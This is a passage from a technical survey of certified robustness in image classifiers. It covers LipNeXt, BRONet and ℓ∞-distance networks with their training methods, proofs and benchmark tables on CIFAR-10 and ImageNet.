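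The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss in a ten-layer network raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. But it is unclear how much of the gain comes from annealing. On CIFAR-100, where the new loss gained 1.3 points at 36/255, changing β from 1 to 7 made a difference of only 0.24 points. Lai and colleagues do not report results for β = 0, which would be AOL's loss without annealing.

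The table shows how each change affected accuracy on ImageNet without generated images, in per cent. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with dense layers | 47.3 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| Logit-annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 18.7 |
| Pooling that preserves length | 48.8 | 37.1 | 18.8 |
| Block reflectors (BRONet) | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |

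At 36/255, the loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained and the block reflectors for 0.5. The choice of layer also made little difference on CIFAR-10, where block reflectors certified 78.3% and GloRo-controlled convolutions 78.1%. These figures come from the previous section's comparison of seven layer types, which Lai and colleagues ran in the LiResNet architecture. To fit within memory limits, they cut the backbone from 12 layers to six for Cayley and two for LOT, so those two layer types might do better on hardware with more memory.

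They also attacked a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At radius 36/255, the network's accuracy was 76.1% under attack and its certified accuracy was 69.9%. At 108/255, the figures were 62.6% and 40.4%, so many stable predictions may go uncertified at larger radii.

### LipNeXt: training on the orthogonal manifold

The orthogonal layers described so far store an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself. The set of all orthogonal matrices forms a curved surface, the orthogonal manifold, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. Hu and colleagues therefore turn each step into a small rotation:

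1. They compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. They take the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.
3. They replace X by X · exp(−ηS), where η sets the size of the step.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, as in SOC, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In practice the optimizer Adam also rescales the steps.

Because its updates are small, LipNeXt can approximate the matrix exponential with a few terms of the series instead of computing it in full at every step, which would be slow. Let A be the update and ‖A‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ‖A‖ is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. It adds the next term for norms up to 0.25 and another for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger updates. SOC cannot use this shortcut because it takes the exponential of a whole weight matrix, whose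 norm can reach 1.8.

With three terms, a rotation by a small angle θ stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8. For ‖A‖ below 0.05, that is at most two parts in ten million per step. An ImageNet epoch has about 1,250 steps with batches of 1,024 images, so the error could grow to 0.02% per matrix. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt removes this error by computing the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replacing X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix closest to X.

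The optimizer also uses Lookahead, which regularly moves the weights halfway back to their values from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum of the updates made since then.

### Shifts instead of convolutions

LipNeXt mixes information between neighbouring pixels by shifting one sixteenth of the channels up by one pixel, and equal shares down, left and right, wrapping around at the edges. The other three quarters stay in place. The shift has no weights and preserves the ℓ2 norm exactly.

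Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Under the theorem, such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution is then a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The paper omits a condition on image size that the theorem needs. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length although all three weights are non-zero. The published proof shows only that the squared weights add up to 1 and that the weights add up to 1 or −1, and this kernel satisfies both conditions. The theorem holds if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a kernel of width k. In one dimension, a convolution preserves length only if the kernel is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel has several non-zero weights, a copy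 can be shifted so that its first non-zero weight overlaps the last non-zero weight of the original. No other non-zero weights overlap, and the product of these two is not zero, so the kernel and the copy are not perpendicular. Feature maps in image networks are normally much larger than the kernel, so the gap in the proof has little practical importance.

Each LipNeXt block surrounds the shift S with an orthogonal matrix R and its transpose, and then applies another orthogonal matrix M and an activation σ:

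x ↦ σ(M Rᵀ S(R(x + p)) + b).

The vector b is a trainable bias. The term p adds a trainable number at each position, so that the network's output can depend on where in the image a feature lies. Without the shift, Rᵀ and R would cancel.

RᵀSR is a convolution over several channels, although Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt as convolution-free. Its kernel is shaped like a plus sign, with one projector at the centre and one at each of the four neighbouring pixels. The projectors keep mutually perpendicular parts of the channel vector and sum to I. BCOP's kernel [P, I − P] has the same structure with two pixels. LipNeXt computes its orthogonal convolution with two matrix products and a shift, without building a kernel or using Fourier transforms.

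The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 it is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. Rotating a pair (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2), taking the absolute value of the first number, and rotating back gives (max(a, b), min(a, b)). The neighbouring orthogonal matrices can learn these rotations, so the two activations have the same expressive power. Other values of β make the network more or less nonlinear.

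The table shows how changing single parts of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt affects its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, in per cent, without generated images.

| Version | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard (β = 0.75) | 73.2 |
| No correction after each epoch | 72.3 |
| No Lookahead | 72.4 |
| No shift | 53.6 |
| All channels shifted | 67.4 |
| No position term | 72.1 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping around | 72.6 |
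| MaxMin activation | 72.7 |
| Absolute value of every channel | 72.5 |

Only the shift has a large effect. Without it, the blocks process every position separately, but the network still certifies more than half of the images.

### How LipNeXt scales

Doubling the number of blocks or widening the network by a factor of √2 doubles the number of parameters, because each block has two square matrices. Hu and colleagues tested both changes on 400 ImageNet classes. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1, in per cent.

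| Approximate parameters | 32 blocks, increasing width | 2,048 channels, increasing depth |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| 134 million | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| 268 million | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 537 million | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| 1.07 billion | 30.0 | 26.8 |

Each doubling through width adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Depth seems to stop helping after 64 blocks, but the evidence is inconsistent. In a separate comparison of billion-parameter networks, Hu and colleagues report 28.9% for 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, compared with 26.8% here, and do not explain the difference. In that comparison, 32 blocks did best, with 30.0%.

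### Benchmark results

The next table compares the networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hu and colleagues measured the training times on a machine with eight H100 graphics cards. They used two such machines for the largest network and converted its training time to the equivalent for one machine. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
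|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 5.3 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | not given | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | not given | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The larger LipNeXt leads BRONet in certified accuracy by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images, and by 0.5 points when BRONet does. Its leads in clean accuracy in the same two comparisons are 7.7 and 4.7 points. The parameter count for LiResNet comes from its original paper, while the LipNeXt paper lists 51 million for LiResNet.

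A separately trained LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. LiResNet reached 18.8% and 14.2%, and BRONet has no published figure at this radius. Raising every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by one step out of 255 is an ℓ2 change of 1.52, which is larger than the certified radius.

The billion-parameter LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes less time per epoch, partly because it trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format and had to use 32 bits, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles poorly at low precision. Low precision also affects the certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false.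 Training the largest LipNeXt for 400 epochs, the number used for LiResNet and BRONet, would take about five days per radius on one eight-card machine.

On CIFAR-10, generated images make more difference than the choice between these architectures. Accuracies are again in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
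| LiResNet++ | 83 million | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.5 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

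LipNeXt dates from January 2026, and no stronger deterministic ℓ2 results seem to have appeared since.

### Is data or architecture the limit?

Researchers disagree about what limits these networks. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that the networks underfit, and report that the original LiResNet lacked the capacity to overfit even CIFAR-10. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) likewise states that fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing from it.

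Prach and Lampert (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They find that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the training images robustly but are not as robust on new images, and that the amount of data is the main factor. They trained their final networks for 3,000 epochs, compared with 800 for LiResNet on CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the disagreement.

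They also prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and a last coordinate equal to δ or −δ for some tiny δ. The sign of the last coordinate gives the label. The other coordinates also determine it, through a rule picked at random from all possible rules. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to learn the random rule, and the training examples give no information about combinations they don't include. With 50,000 examples and d = 23, the training set covers at most 1.2% of the 4.2 million combinations. No learning method can then exceed 50.6% robust accuracy on average over the possible rules, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

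The theorem shows only that such a gap is possible, since photographs are not labelled by random rules. Prach and Lampert find a milder version of the gap in CIFAR-10. When they project the images onto directions that contain only a tiny part of the variation between images, an ordinary network still classifies them well. A robust network cannot rely on those directions, because small perturbations can overwhelm the differences between images along them.

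Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy (see the previous section). If that rate held, ten more points would take four times as many real photographs. Generated images help much less. Adding four million of them enlarged the training set about 80-fold, or more than six doublings, but raised BRONet's certified accuracy by only 7.7 points. The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so it can supply variations on them but no new observations.

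*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found that adding more generated images eventually stops helping. Generated images improved certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points, with the largest gains in networks that had a large gap between training and test accuracy. One million images closed most of that gap, and five or ten million did about as well. After that, weaker regularization and longer training brought further gains, which suggests that the networks were now limited by their ability to fit the data.

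Extra training data also helps more when the network has more capacity. With the same generator and an equal mix of real and generated images, the original LiResNet gained 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, from 66.9% to 70.1%, while the version with orthogonal dense layers gained 6.4, from 69.2% to 75.6%. Hu, Leino and colleagues think that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its capacity on unusual examples. But training on generated images alone gave 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the best mix.

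LipNeXt shows that the effect of adding parameters depends on the size of the dataset. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, accuracy was still rising at both radii when the model grew from one to two billion parameters. BRONet gained 3.1 points on ImageNet from training with generated images, but Hu and colleagues have not reported results for LipNeXt trained this way.

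## The ℓ∞-distance network

A network certified in ℓ2 can still be fragile in ℓ∞. When Lai and colleagues attacked a BRONet on CIFAR-10, changing each colour value by up to 8/255, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 21.0%. The dimension barrier limits randomized smoothing at this radius, and conventional networks whose linear layers are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ cannot represent some very simple functions. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the linear layer with neurons that measure distance.

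### A neuron that measures distance

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation. An ℓ∞-distance neuron with weights w and bias b computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

For example, with w = (0.2, 0.7) and b = 0, the input (0.5, 0.6) differs from the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, so the output is 0.3. The neuron is nonlinear, so it needs no separate activation function. A small output means the input is close to the weights, so the network uses the negatives of the last layer's outputs as class scores.

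To prove that the neuron is 1-Lipschitz, take two inputs x and x′. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞,

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The outputs u(x) and u(x′) therefore differ by at most ‖x − x′‖∞. This is true of every neuron in a layer. The ℓ∞ norm of the change in the layer's output is the largest change in any one neuron, so the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Composing such layers keeps the constant at 1, whatever the width and depth of the network.

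The weights can take any values, so training doesn't have to orthogonalize matrices or estimate singular values. By the margin rule, the certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

### Why the ℓ2 version fails

A neuron that measures ℓ2 distance is also 1-Lipschitz, by the same inequality, but a layer of such neurons is not. Suppose k neurons have the same weights. An input change that moves one output by t moves all of them by t, so the output vector moves by √k · t in ℓ2. With 5,120 neurons, the layer can magnify a change by a factor of about 72. In ℓ1, the factor can reach 5,120. In ℓ∞, the output vector moves by only t, regardless of k.

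Dividing the outputs by √k would restore the ℓ2 bound. But if the neurons respond to perpendicular directions, the layer already doesn't magnify changes, and the division would shrink every change by a factor of 72. AdderNet, a network that uses ℓ1 distances to avoid multiplications, looks similar to an ℓ∞-distance network but has no robustness guarantee, even in ℓ1.

### Approximating any 1-Lipschitz function

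Zhang and colleagues prove that distance networks can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Let f be the function to approximate. Each point z defines a pyramid,

P(x) = f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞,

which touches f at z and falls away from there with slope 1. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, it cannot fall faster than the pyramid does, so the pyramid never rises above f. Now place pyramids on a grid so fine that every x lies within ε/2 of some grid point z. Between z and x, f rises by at most ε/2 and the pyramid falls by at most ε/2, so they are at most ε apart at x. The maximum of all the pyramids is therefore within ε of f everywhere.

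For example, if f is zero between 0 and 1, pyramids at 0, 0.5 and 1 give a zigzag that touches zero at those three points and dips to −0.25 between them. The maximum of 1-Lipschitz functions is always 1-Lipschitz, but their sum may not be, so the well-known proof for ordinary ReLU networks, which adds up many small bumps, would not work here.

To build the maximum, the network must copy a number, negate it and pick the larger of two numbers. Suppose all inputs to a neuron lie between −C and C. If the weight for input j is −2C, the other weights are 0 and the bias is −2C, then |xⱼ + 2C| is at least C and every other difference is at most C, so the neuron returns xⱼ. Changing the weight for input j to 2C gives −xⱼ. Setting two weights to −2C gives the larger of the two inputs.

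With d input values, d neurons in each layer copy the input forward, another computes the current pyramid, and one more stores the largest value so far. A width of d + 2 is therefore enough, but the depth grows with the number of pyramids. On CIFAR-10, an error of 0.1 would require a grid of 10³⁰⁷² points. The theorem shows that a deep enough network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but not that a network of practical size can.

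For inputs of 0 or 1, taking the maximum is the same as a logical OR. Zhang and colleagues use this in their later work on Lipschitz networks and Boolean functions to show that two layers of distance neurons can represent any Boolean function exactly.

### A network that certifies its whole training set

Robustly classifying a finite training set takes far fewer neurons than approximating an arbitrary function. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-layer construction for any r-separated dataset, meaning one in which examples with different labels are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞.

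The first layer has one neuron per training example, with that example as its weights and a bias of 0. It computes the distance from the input to every training example. The second layer has one neuron per class. Its weight is C for each example of its own class and 0 for all others, and its bias is −C, where C is at least twice as large as any of the distances. If the distances are D₁, …, Dₙ, the neuron for class j outputs

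max( C − min Dᵢ over class j, max Dᵢ over other classes ) − C = −min Dᵢ over class j.

The first term is always larger because C is so large. Each class score is therefore the negative distance to the nearest training example of that class. This second layer uses the scores directly, without changing their sign again. At a training example, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, so the margin exceeds 2r and the network certifies a radius of r.

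Suppose each image has two pixels, and the training set consists of cats at (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9) and a dog at (0.8, 0.4). Let C be 4. The table gives the outputs for the second cat and for a new image at (0.4, 0.7).

| | Second cat (0.3, 0.9) | New image (0.4, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to first cat | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Distance to second cat | 0 | 0.2 |
| Distance to dog | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cat score | 4 − 4 = 0 | 3.8 − 4 = −0.2 |
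| Dog score | 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 | 3.6 − 4 = −0.4 |
| Certified radius | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The certificate for the new image cannot be any larger, because moving the image by 0.1 in both coordinates, to (0.5, 0.6), puts it at distance 0.3 from both the second cat and the dog.

CIFAR-10 and MNIST both meet the condition. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements that put r at 0.106 (about 27/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.369 for MNIST, above the usual test radii of 8/255 and 0.3. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the two-layer construction needs 50,000 hidden neurons. A six-layer version needs about 16,000 per layer, roughly three times the width of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained.

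None of this guarantees good accuracy on new images. The construction memorizes the training set, and it would fit random labels just as well if all the images were far enough apart. On a new image it acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single colour value, and the nearest training image may belong to a different class.

The original paper includes an upper bound on robust test error for problems with two classes. Its two main terms are the share of training examples with small margins and a quantity of order LW²/√n, where L is the depth, W is the width and n is the number of training examples. With the depth and width that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the second term is about 700,000 before constants and logarithmic factors. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about a network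 of this size.

### Sparse gradients and how to train despite them

The CIFAR-10 network has five hidden layers of 5,120 distance neurons and an output layer of ten, with about 121 million weights. Ordinary gradient descent changes very few of them. A distance neuron's output depends only on the input that differs most from its weight, so usually only one of the neuron's thousands of weights has a nonzero gradient. The gradient it passes back to the previous layer also has a single nonzero entry. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network directly from random weights, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch.

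Their main remedy is to train with the ℓp distance and raise p gradually. The gradient of ‖x − w‖ₚ has an entry of size

(|xᵢ − wᵢ| / ‖x − w‖ₚ)^(p−1)

for every input. If two inputs differ from their weights by 0.30 and 0.25, the entries are 0.83 and 0.23 at p = 8, compared with 1 and 0 for the ℓ∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, training keeps p at 8 for 100 epochs, raises it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, and uses the true ℓ∞ distance for the last 50. The certificate applies only to the final network.

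The outputs also grow from layer to layer, because distances are never negative. With random weights of standard deviation 1 and an input of zeros, the first layer's outputs are roughly √(2 ln d) for d inputs, or about 4 when d is 3,072, and each later layer adds more. Batch normalization subtracts the average output and divides by the standard deviation, but the division would change the Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues only subtract the average. After training, the stored averages act as fixed biases, which leave the constant at 1.

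Deeper networks were also harder to train. With random initial weights, going from seven to ten layers lowered *training* accuracy from 63.8% to 58.7%. Starting each layer close to the identity map helps, using the copying trick from the approximation proof. In layers with as many outputs as inputs, neuron j starts with a weight of −10 for input j. It then returns xⱼ + 10, and subtracting the average removes the 10. With this change, ten layers reached 68.8% training accuracy, but test accuracy stayed between 56.6% and 57.2% for every depth from five to ten layers.

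Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step to prevent overfitting, also had to change. The ordinary version limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which controls the size of a dot product but not of an ℓ∞ distance. Zhang and colleagues instead penalize the ℓp norm, with the same p as in the neurons, and subtract

λ(|wᵢ| / ‖w‖ₚ)^(p−2) wᵢ

from each weight, where λ sets the strength. At p = 2 this is ordinary weight decay, and at large p it shrinks only the largest weights.

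The table shows the effect of these changes on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, in per cent.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance throughout | 28.21 | 7.02 |
| Rising p | 55.63 | 32.56 |
| Rising p, identity start | 56.15 | 32.71 |
| Rising p, identity start, ordinary weight decay | 53.64 | 29.01 |
| Rising p, identity start, ℓp weight decay | 56.80 | 33.30 |

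Nearly all of the gain comes from raising p gradually. Ordinary weight decay does more harm than ℓp weight decay does good.

Both papers also change the settings of the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size plus a small constant. When p is large, most gradients are so close to zero that the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ would outweigh them, so both papers use 10⁻¹⁰. They also give older gradients less weight in the running estimate, because those gradients become misleading as p changes.

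### A conventional network on top

Zhang and colleagues got their best results from a hybrid that replaces the output layer with a small conventional network with 512 hidden neurons. The distance layers then act as a robust feature extractor, because no feature changes by more than ε if no input value does. It is therefore enough to certify the conventional network for all features within ε of their current values. They do this with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper bounds through the network. The certificate is still deterministic, but it no longer follows from the margin alone, and the training loss has to include the bounds.

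On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the hybrid raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 35.42% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.80% to 50.80%. The identity start added 5.3 points of certified accuracy, much more than in the pure distance network. An eight-layer version with five convolutional layers reached only 34.30% certified accuracy, although it used more than four times as much computation. This is surprising because convolutions usually help with images, but Zhang and colleagues reused the fully connected network's training settings and describe the result as preliminary.

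The follow-up paper suggests that if a pure distance network can certify an entire training set but works better in practice with a conventional network on top, the problem may be in how it is trained.

### How the relaxation undermined the loss

The original training used the hinge loss max(θ − margin, 0), where the threshold θ is the target margin. Zhang and colleagues repeated this training on CIFAR-10 and found that only 1.62% of the training images ended with a margin above θ. After 4,000 epochs of training, the share was still below 2.5%.

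When almost every margin is below θ, the loss is effectively θ minus the average margin, so neither θ nor the radius to certify affects what the network learns. Raising a margin from 0.30 to 0.31 reduces the loss as much as raising another from 0.06 to 0.07, although only the second change produces a new certificate at 8/255.

Part of the cause was the threshold itself. It was 80/255, five times the margin needed for a radius of 8/255. But smaller thresholds gave worse results, even on the training images. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the ℓp distance. For inputs with d values,

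|‖x − w‖ₚ − ‖x′ − w‖ₚ| ≤ ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ d^(1/p) · ‖x − x′‖∞,

so a relaxed layer can magnify an ℓ∞ change by up to d^(1/p), and L layers of equal width by up to d^(L/p). At p = 8 the factor is 2.7 for the first layer, which has 3,072 inputs, and 2.9 for each of the other five. Together they allow a Lipschitz constant of 568. The bound falls to 1.66 at p = 100 and to 1.05 at p = 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues took a trained network, set p back to 8 without changing the weights, and used gradient attacks to find how far small changes to the input could move the scores. The steepest slopes they found averaged 123.5 over the test images and reached 168.4. These slopes are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so the large values are not just the result of a loose upper bound.

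With a constant of 120, a margin of 80/255 certifies a radius of only a third of one brightness step. Early in training, an image can therefore meet the threshold while lying almost on the decision boundary. A small θ makes this worse, because the loss stops widening a margin once it passes the threshold. When p starts to rise, the network becomes less steep and the margins shrink sharply. By then the gradients are becoming sparse, and training can no longer restore the margins. In the experiment with 4,000 epochs, the share of images with margins above the threshold dropped sharply when p began to rise and did not recover while p was increasing.

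### The replacement loss

Since training needs the relaxation, Zhang and colleagues changed the loss instead. For an image with margin m, the new loss is

λ · CE(s · scores) + min(max(1 − m/θ, 0), 1).

CE, the ordinary cross-entropy loss, has no threshold, so it keeps widening the margins while the Lipschitz constant is large. A distance network cannot scale its own outputs, so the loss multiplies the scores by a trainable number s, which is discarded after training.

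The second term is a clipped hinge loss. It is 0 for a margin of θ or more, rises to 1 as the margin falls to zero, and stays at 1 for misclassified images. It therefore has a gradient only for correctly classified images with a margin below θ. This suits the last phase of training, when a misclassified image is unlikely to become robust. The weight λ falls from 0.1 to 0.0005 while p rises from 8 to 1,000, and λ is zero in the final epochs. Training thus moves from cross-entropy to the clipped hinge loss as the network approaches a Lipschitz constant of 1.

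On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 33.30% to 40.06% with the same architecture, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. The new training ran for 1,300 epochs instead of 800, but the extra epochs made little difference, since certified accuracy was still 39.61% with 800.

The table compares several losses, each with its best settings. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
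|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.80 | 33.30 |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58 | 33.23 |
| Cross-entropy with offset | 53.37 | 34.91 |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | 53.51 | 39.24 |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 54.30 | 40.06 |

Cross-entropy with an offset is essentially AOL's loss with a trainable temperature, and it helps only slightly here. Most of the gain comes from adding the clipped hinge term. Lowering λ during training adds less than a percentage point but makes the result much less sensitive to the choice of λ. When λ was lowered, certified accuracy exceeded 39% for all 20 combinations of starting and final values. With a fixed λ of 0.005, it fell to 37.03% and varied widely between runs. With λ at zero throughout, the network stayed at chance level, because the clipped term provides no training signal for misclassified images and nearly all images start out misclassified.

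The best threshold was 48/255, three times the 16/255 margin that the certificate needs. On the training images, certified accuracy peaked at a threshold close to 16/255. The difference suggests that margins shrink on new images, so the training threshold has to be larger than the certificate requires.

### Accuracy and training time

The next table gives the clean and certified accuracy (%) of the original pure network, the hybrid, and the pure network trained with the new loss.

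| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Original (clean / certified) | Hybrid (clean / certified) | New loss (clean / certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.66 / 97.70 | 98.86 / 97.60 | 98.93 / 97.95 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 92.64 | 98.56 / 93.09 | 98.56 / 93.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 65.62 / 51.05 | 60.61 / 54.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.80 / 33.30 | 50.80 / 35.42 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 55.05 / 19.28 | not given | 48.50 / 29.04 |
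| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | not given | 21.82 / 16.31 | 12.57 / 11.04 |

MNIST leaves little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the new loss helps more as the radius grows, which fits the diagnosis that the old loss failed to produce large margins. For comparison, Lai and colleagues list IBP and two related methods for conventional networks, which certify about 35% at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a paper on certified training for ReLU networks, omits this setting from its comparison because Lipschitz-based methods perform best there.

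The certificates are also close to the best possible for these networks. Under a gradient attack with 100 steps, the network with the new loss kept 41.84% accuracy at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 40.06% and 41.84%, so a tighter certification method could add less than two points. The gap for BRONet was wider, especially at the larger of its two radii. Low clean accuracy limits the distance network even at small radii. At 2/255 it certifies 54.12% of the images but classifies only 60.61% correctly, so a better certificate could add at most 6.5 points.

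The network takes about as long to train as a conventional one of the same size. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhang and colleagues measured 19.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 epoch with the original method and 18.9 with the new loss, so the full runs of 800 and 1,300 epochs take about 4.4 and 6.8 hours respectively. Certifying all 10,000 test images takes 1.73 seconds.

The new loss did not work as well on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The pure network certified 11.04% of the images, compared with 16.31% for the older hybrid. The pure network classified only 12.57% of the images correctly, though it certified nearly all of those. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this way of training does not suit datasets with many classes.

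## SortNet, and rival ℓ∞ certificates from interval bounds

Linear layers with controlled weights certify useful ℓ2 radii, but in ℓ∞ they did much worse than distance neurons, for reasons that were at first unknown. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to simple logical functions such as OR in their 2022 paper, which also contains the general margin rule. This led them to SortNet, a generalization of the distance network. The main alternative is to train an ordinary ReLU network so that interval bounds, or a slower search, can prove its predictions stable.

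### Why linear layers fail in ℓ∞

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues study networks that alternate such layers with 1-Lipschitz activations applied to each feature separately. Their test inputs are lists of d zeros and ones, labelled by a Boolean function such as OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, or AND, which gives 1 only if all of them are.

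Any two different inputs of this kind are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 for all of them. But for every non-constant function that depends only on the number of ones, such as OR or AND, there is a dataset on which no network of the restricted kind certifies every example at a radius above 1/(2d).

For OR, the proof compares the all-zero input with the d inputs that contain a single 1. Changing input i from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer neuron by at most |wᵢ|. The neuron's absolute weights sum to at most 1, so its d changes do too. Each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted combination of these neurons, again with absolute weights summing to at most 1, so the same limit holds there and in every later layer, including for the two class scores. For at least one i, the changes in the two scores therefore add up to at most 2/d. The all-zero input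 and the input with a 1 at position i have different labels, so the gap between the scores must change sign, and the margins at these two inputs add up to at most 2/d. At least one margin is then at most 1/d, and the ℓ∞ radius at that input, which is half the margin, is at most 1/(2d).

With two inputs, the limit is 1/4. A network can reach it with scores s for "true" and −s for "false", where s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4. The gap between the two scores is −1/2 at (0, 0), 1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 3/2 at (1, 1), so the smallest margin is 1/2. An attacker who raises both inputs from 0 to 0.25 reaches the decision boundary. If s were max(x₁, x₂) − 1/2, every margin would be 1 and the radius would be 1/2.

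The restricted network cannot compute that maximum. One could try the identity

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

Each term on the right meets the weight limit, but adding them takes two weights of 1. The network has to halve the sum, which also halves the margin.

The comparison used for OR also limits how well these networks can approximate the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1. For some i, the output changes by at most 1/d while the maximum changes by 1. The errors at the two inputs add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least

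1/2 − 1/(2d).

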